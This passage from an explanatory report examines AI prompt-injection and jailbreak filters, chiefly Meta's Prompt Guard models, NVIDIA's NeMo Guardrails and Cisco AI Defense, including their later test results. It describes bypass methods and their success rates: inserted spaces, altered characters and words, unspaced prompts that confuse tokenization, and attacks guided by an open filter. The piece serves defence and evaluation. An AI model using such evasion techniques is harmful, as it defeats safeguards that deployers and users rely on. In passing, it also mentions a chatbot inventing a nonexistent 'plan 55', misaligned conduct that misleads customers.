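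Six days is very little time for a company to repair and retest a model, and the public issue left Meta even less. Still, there was reason to publish quickly, because customers run their own copies of the classifier, which Meta couldn't repair for them as it could a service on its own computers. They needed to know about the weakness before they relied on the model. The program probably gave attackers little extra help, because the change is simple enough to make from a description. But the post offered customers no specific countermeasure for the meantime, only general advice to keep evaluating their security tools and to use several layers of protection.

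The press picked up the story at once. *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists articles from 29 July to 1 August. The first, in The Register, was headlined "Meta's AI safety system defeated by the space bar". Prompt Guard was only one of several safety tools that Meta had released with Llama 3.1, and the headline did not account for the LLM's own refusals. SC Media reported the refusals and the split between the two labels, but it repeated the claim that detection had been perfect before the change without asking what the labels meant.

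The database's automatic classifier also applied the same distinction inconsistently. It classified the case as a hazard, meaning a credible risk of future harm, because nobody had reported any harm. Yet it classified one of the articles, by ChannelE2E, as describing an incident, on the grounds that the security failure had already happened.

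## August 2024 to 2026: repairs, later tests and changes in practice

### Meta's repair

Cisco's later version of the Robust Intelligence post, which reports that Meta fixed the weakness in Prompt-Guard-86M, doesn't explain how.

The fix was probably a step that cleans up text before it reaches the classifier. DragonHPC, which makes software for running programs across many computers, includes such a step in its tools for Prompt-Guard-86M. Its documentation for *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard* describes the step as a hotfix that removes spaces breaking up longer tokens, so that the classifier receives whole words again. DragonHPC isn't part of Meta, but its tools share a function name with Meta's own helper code, so DragonHPC may well have taken the step from there.

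A patch like this leaves the classifier unchanged, so it protects a company that runs the classifier through the patched code but not one that loads the model directly. In September 2026, the model's files on Hugging Face still included a checksum (a code for verifying a download) labelled 15 July 2024, two weeks before Robust Intelligence published its test. This suggests that Meta never replaced the model.

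In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta now tells developers to move to the classifier's successor, but many systems still fetch the original. In September 2026, Hugging Face showed 4,494,080 downloads of it for the previous 30 days, the period the count covers according to a reply in the forum thread *Model download statistics*. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, so one automated system that fetches the model whenever it restarts can add many downloads a month. The count doesn't show how many users the model has or how many of the systems fetching it use the patch.

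### Prompt Guard 2

Meta released Llama Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025, this time with the defence against inserted spaces built into the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. *Tokenization Confusion* (Chester, 2025), a post for the security company SpecterOps, explains that the tokenizer removes all the spaces and then splits the remaining string into the most probable series of tokens, so extra spaces make no difference. Customers get this protection automatically because the tokenizer comes with the model.

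Meta also narrowed the classifier's job by dropping the "injection" label, leaving only "benign" and "malicious". According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, a text is malicious if it explicitly tries to override an LLM's earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or likely to succeed. By that definition, most of the 450 requests in Robust Intelligence's test would be benign, so rerunning the same prompts would reveal little about the new model.

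The third change was to the training. A classifier can learn the harmless examples in its training data too closely and then raise false alarms on harmless text of other kinds. To discourage this, Meta added a penalty based on a quantity called energy. In the research that Meta cites as its inspiration, a text's energy is calculated from the classifier's raw scores for the possible labels. With a score of b for "benign" and m for "malicious", it is:

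E = −ln(eᵇ + eᵐ)

The energy is about −8 if b is 8 and m is −2, and about −2 if b is 2 and m is −1. Meta's modified version of the method penalises large negative energies on harmless training texts, which pushes the model towards more moderate scores for them.

Meta measured the result as recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of attacks a model catches when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. On Meta's English test set, this rose from 21.2% for the original model to 97.5% for the new one. A smaller version with 22 million parameters caught 88.7% in about a fifth of the time.

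Meta's figures for the area under the curve (AUC) help explain such a large jump. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. It rose only from 0.987 to 0.998, so the original model already ranked most attacks above most harmless texts. But it gave extremely high scores to a small share of harmless texts, like the sentence praising Mark Zuckerberg. Keeping false alarms down to 1% therefore required a threshold so high that most attacks scored below it.

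The test set is private, so outsiders can't check the 97.5%. Meta built it from different datasets than the training data, so it fairly tests whether the model recognises unfamiliar attacks. But it doesn't measure resistance to adaptive attacks, and Meta still warns in the model card that attackers may find ways around the classifier. Meta also ran the models on AgentDojo, a public test in which LLM agents carry out tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. With each filter set to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%, the new model prevented 81.2% of attacks and the original 67.6%, a much smaller improvement than on the private test.

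### Later tests of the filters

Researchers soon confirmed that the weakness wasn't limited to inserted spaces. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested twelve ways of altering characters on six filters. On average, these got 70% of injections and 73% of jailbreaks past the original Prompt Guard, and 73% of jailbreaks past a newer detector from NVIDIA. Changing selected words got an average of only 3% of injections and 13% of jailbreaks past Prompt Guard. The second version of a filter from the company Protect AI was more vulnerable to altered words, which got 68% of injections past it, than to altered characters, which got 20% past. A filter that withstands one kind of change may be easy to fool with another. Four of the five researchers worked at Mindgard, an AI security company, so they too had a commercial interest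 in such findings.

Chester reported that Prompt Guard 2 could also be bypassed. If a prompt has no spaces, the tokenizer may split it in the wrong places, which can hide the words that the classifier relies on. He made a few examples by hand and didn't measure a success rate, but the LLM Qwen began to follow one of the prompts that the classifier had passed.

Prompt Guard 2's results differ widely across evaluations with ordinary attacks. Shire and Kim (2026) compared seven detectors in *PIDS-Bench*, using a public collection of attacks and harmless texts. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports a test on attacks against LLM agents. Mozilla.ai gives its own measurements in *Prompt Guard 2*, its documentation for the model.

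| Test of Prompt Guard 2 | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, private English test set | 97.5% | 1% (fixed by the threshold) |
| Mozilla.ai, *Prompt Guard 2* | 97.3% | 3.2% |
| Shire and Kim | 36.9% | 15.2% |
| *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | 13.6% | 0.08% |

The results vary partly because the tests count different things as attacks. Mozilla.ai's 97.3% is for attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to make an LLM reveal a password. On another set of attacks, the model's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged texts that are real attacks, was 0.24 out of 1. In Shire and Kim's collection, 29% of the attacks are explicit orders to ignore earlier instructions, the kind that Meta's definition describes most directly. The others include role-play and requests for protected information. A company worried about these other attacks needs something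 besides Prompt Guard 2, even if the model does well on Meta's test.

The detection rate also depends on the threshold. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, the model caught few attacks at its default threshold but flagged fewer than one harmless text in a thousand. Its AUC was 0.93, so a lower threshold would have caught many more attacks but raised some additional false alarms.

Prompt Guard 2 seems to raise fewer false alarms than the original. Mozilla.ai's 3.2% is for harmless sentences from Li and Liu's set, on which the original was wrong more than 40% of the time. Shire and Kim's higher figure comes from texts chosen because they resemble attacks, such as security documentation. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested the original model on documents that an LLM might look up. The model caught 90% of attacks but also flagged 69%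 of harmless texts, and it couldn't distinguish a planted instruction from an ordinary how-to guide.

Shire and Kim also tested Prompt Guard 2 on 405 attacks with disguised characters. It caught 32%, compared with 37% on their main test. That difference is much smaller than the original Prompt Guard's fall from 450 detections to one. But Shire and Kim's two sets contain different attacks, the disguises didn't include ordinary spaces, and nobody had designed the attacks to beat this particular model.

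### NeMo Guardrails after June 2023

According to NVIDIA's release notes, reproduced in NewReleases' *NVIDIA/NeMo-Guardrails v0.3.0*, the evaluation tool in version 0.3.0 covers the toolkit's separate steps as well as rails such as fact-checking. The same version let developers set the lowest temperature for tasks that should give the same result each time. Both changes would have helped with problems that Robust Intelligence had raised a few weeks earlier, but NVIDIA doesn't mention the company in the notes and may have planned the changes anyway.

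The larger change was in the models that do the checking. The 2023 examples used a general-purpose LLM, but NVIDIA later introduced three smaller, specialised models, one to detect unsafe content, one to keep conversations on approved topics and one to detect jailbreaks. It trained the content model on more than 35,000 examples labelled by people. The topic model is meant to do what the jobs-report bot failed to do, but NVIDIA's announcement includes no accuracy figures for it. In the announcement, NVIDIA also recommends Garak, its free tool for testing LLM applications for data leaks, jailbreaks and other weaknesses.

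By November 2026 the toolkit had reached version 0.24.1. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe support for a newer safety model, Nemotron 3.5, and a way for developers to combine several LLM checks, each with its own prompt and model. Other changes fix faults that could easily lead an operator to mistake a broken filter for one that has found no attacks. Previously, when the toolkit couldn't read a safety model's answer, it could treat the check as passed. It now reports an error. If a check on a reply fails while the toolkit is sending it piece by piece, the toolkit now blocks the reply, which engineers call failing closed.

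NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* still tells developers to treat the example prompts for LLM checks only as a starting point.

The default rails can still help considerably. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports a preliminary test in which an LLM that reads security logs recognised 50 of 200 attacks by itself. With NeMo Guardrails' default kinds of rail, lightly adapted to the task, the system caught 189 and wrongly blocked one harmless log. But the median response time rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a message that passes the checks needs three LLM calls in a row. That delay might be acceptable for log analysis, but few customers would wait that long for each reply from a chatbot.

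### Cisco's filter inside NVIDIA's toolkit

NeMo Guardrails now works with AI Defense, the Cisco product that grew partly out of Robust Intelligence. According to NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration*, a developer can have AI Defense inspect each prompt before it reaches the LLM and each reply before it reaches the user. If Cisco's service doesn't answer within 30 seconds, or returns an unusable response, the toolkit blocks the message by default. The developer can reverse this setting to keep a chatbot running during an outage, but messages then go through unchecked. Users' messages are also sent to Cisco unless the customer has a private installation.

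Companies can now use NVIDIA's toolkit together with AI Defense, Cisco's successor to the AI Firewall. Cisco presents the two products as complementary, with the toolkit providing the structure and AI Defense providing constantly updated protection.

Cisco says in its data sheet that AI Defense tests a customer's model against more than 200 subcategories of threat, then generates guardrails for the weaknesses it finds. Robust Intelligence recommended the same order in 2023. The number of subcategories shows how much the product looks for, not how often it succeeds. Neither Hackett and colleagues nor Shire and Kim included AI Defense in their comparisons, so a buyer can't use their results to judge whether it would withstand the changes that defeated other filters.

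### Cleaning up the input and testing the filter

The simplest defence is to normalise text, which means converting it to a standard form before the filter reads it. Mindgard's *Preprocess Input Text* recommends correcting spelling, detecting unknown words and dealing with characters that look alike. Normalisation can undo only the changes that a developer has foreseen, and it can damage names, product codes and computer code. It can also create a new weakness, as happened with Prompt Guard 2's tokenizer. Developers must also choose whether to send the LLM the original or the cleaned text. The original may contain an instruction that the filter missed but the LLM understands, while any damage to the cleaned text will affect the LLM's answers.

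A company should also test its filter with each attack in several forms, as Robust Intelligence did, and with harmless texts changed in the same ways. It can then train the filter on the attacks it missed, but this may make it flag too many harmless texts. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a detector for agents that use websites. Retraining it on known attacks cut the share that succeeded from about 90% to zero, but false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% with one agent and 76.7% with another. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* reports a similar result with Prompt Guard 2. After fine-tuning, the model caught more attacks hidden in Wikipedia text but also flagged 47% of harmless Wikipedia passages, apparently because it had learned to associate that kind of text with attacks. Meta advises customers to fine-tune the model on their own data, and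 those who do should then test it on harmless text from the same sources.

A detector with a high overall score can still block many harmless prompts. The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 score of 0.988 on familiar data but blocked 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. No threshold brought that rate down to 10% while keeping the F1 score at 0.95 or above. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the rate on everyday messages would probably be lower, but a company can find out how much lower only by testing the filter on its own traffic. This takes staff time, because someone has to confirm that the test messages are harmless. If the filter flags none of 300 randomly chosen harmless messages, the company can be about 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 1%.

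### Layers and limits on access

Companies can also combine filters, as NVIDIA suggests in its catalog. For example, a small classifier could screen everything, with an LLM as a second judge. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached an F1 score of 0.87 as a judge, compared with 0.23 for a version of Prompt Guard. But each extra LLM call adds delay and expense, and attackers can target the LLM judge too.

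Two filters that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their mistakes were independent, but in practice they often aren't. Hackett and colleagues found that using one of Protect AI's open filters to guide attacks on Microsoft's closed one made seven of eight methods more effective for prompt injections. False alarms also add up. If each filter wrongly blocks a different 2% of harmless messages, the pair blocks 4%.

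Limiting what the LLM can access is the one measure that still helps after an attack has passed every filter. Robust Intelligence and NVIDIA recommended this in 2023 for private data, and it matters even more for agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent that summarises web pages doesn't need access to the company's payroll or permission to send email. If an agent needs a risky power, such as making payments, ordinary software can enforce a spending limit and a person can approve large amounts.

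These restrictions take work to build and make the agent less useful, and people who approve requests all day may stop reading them. The restrictions also can't prevent misuse of the access the agent still has. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so a planted instruction might still make it send something it shouldn't. The restrictions also wouldn't have stopped the phone company's bot from inventing plan 55. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a review of defences, concludes that detection mainly helps after a system has been compromised, and that containment and privilege separation still need stronger testing in changing agent environments.
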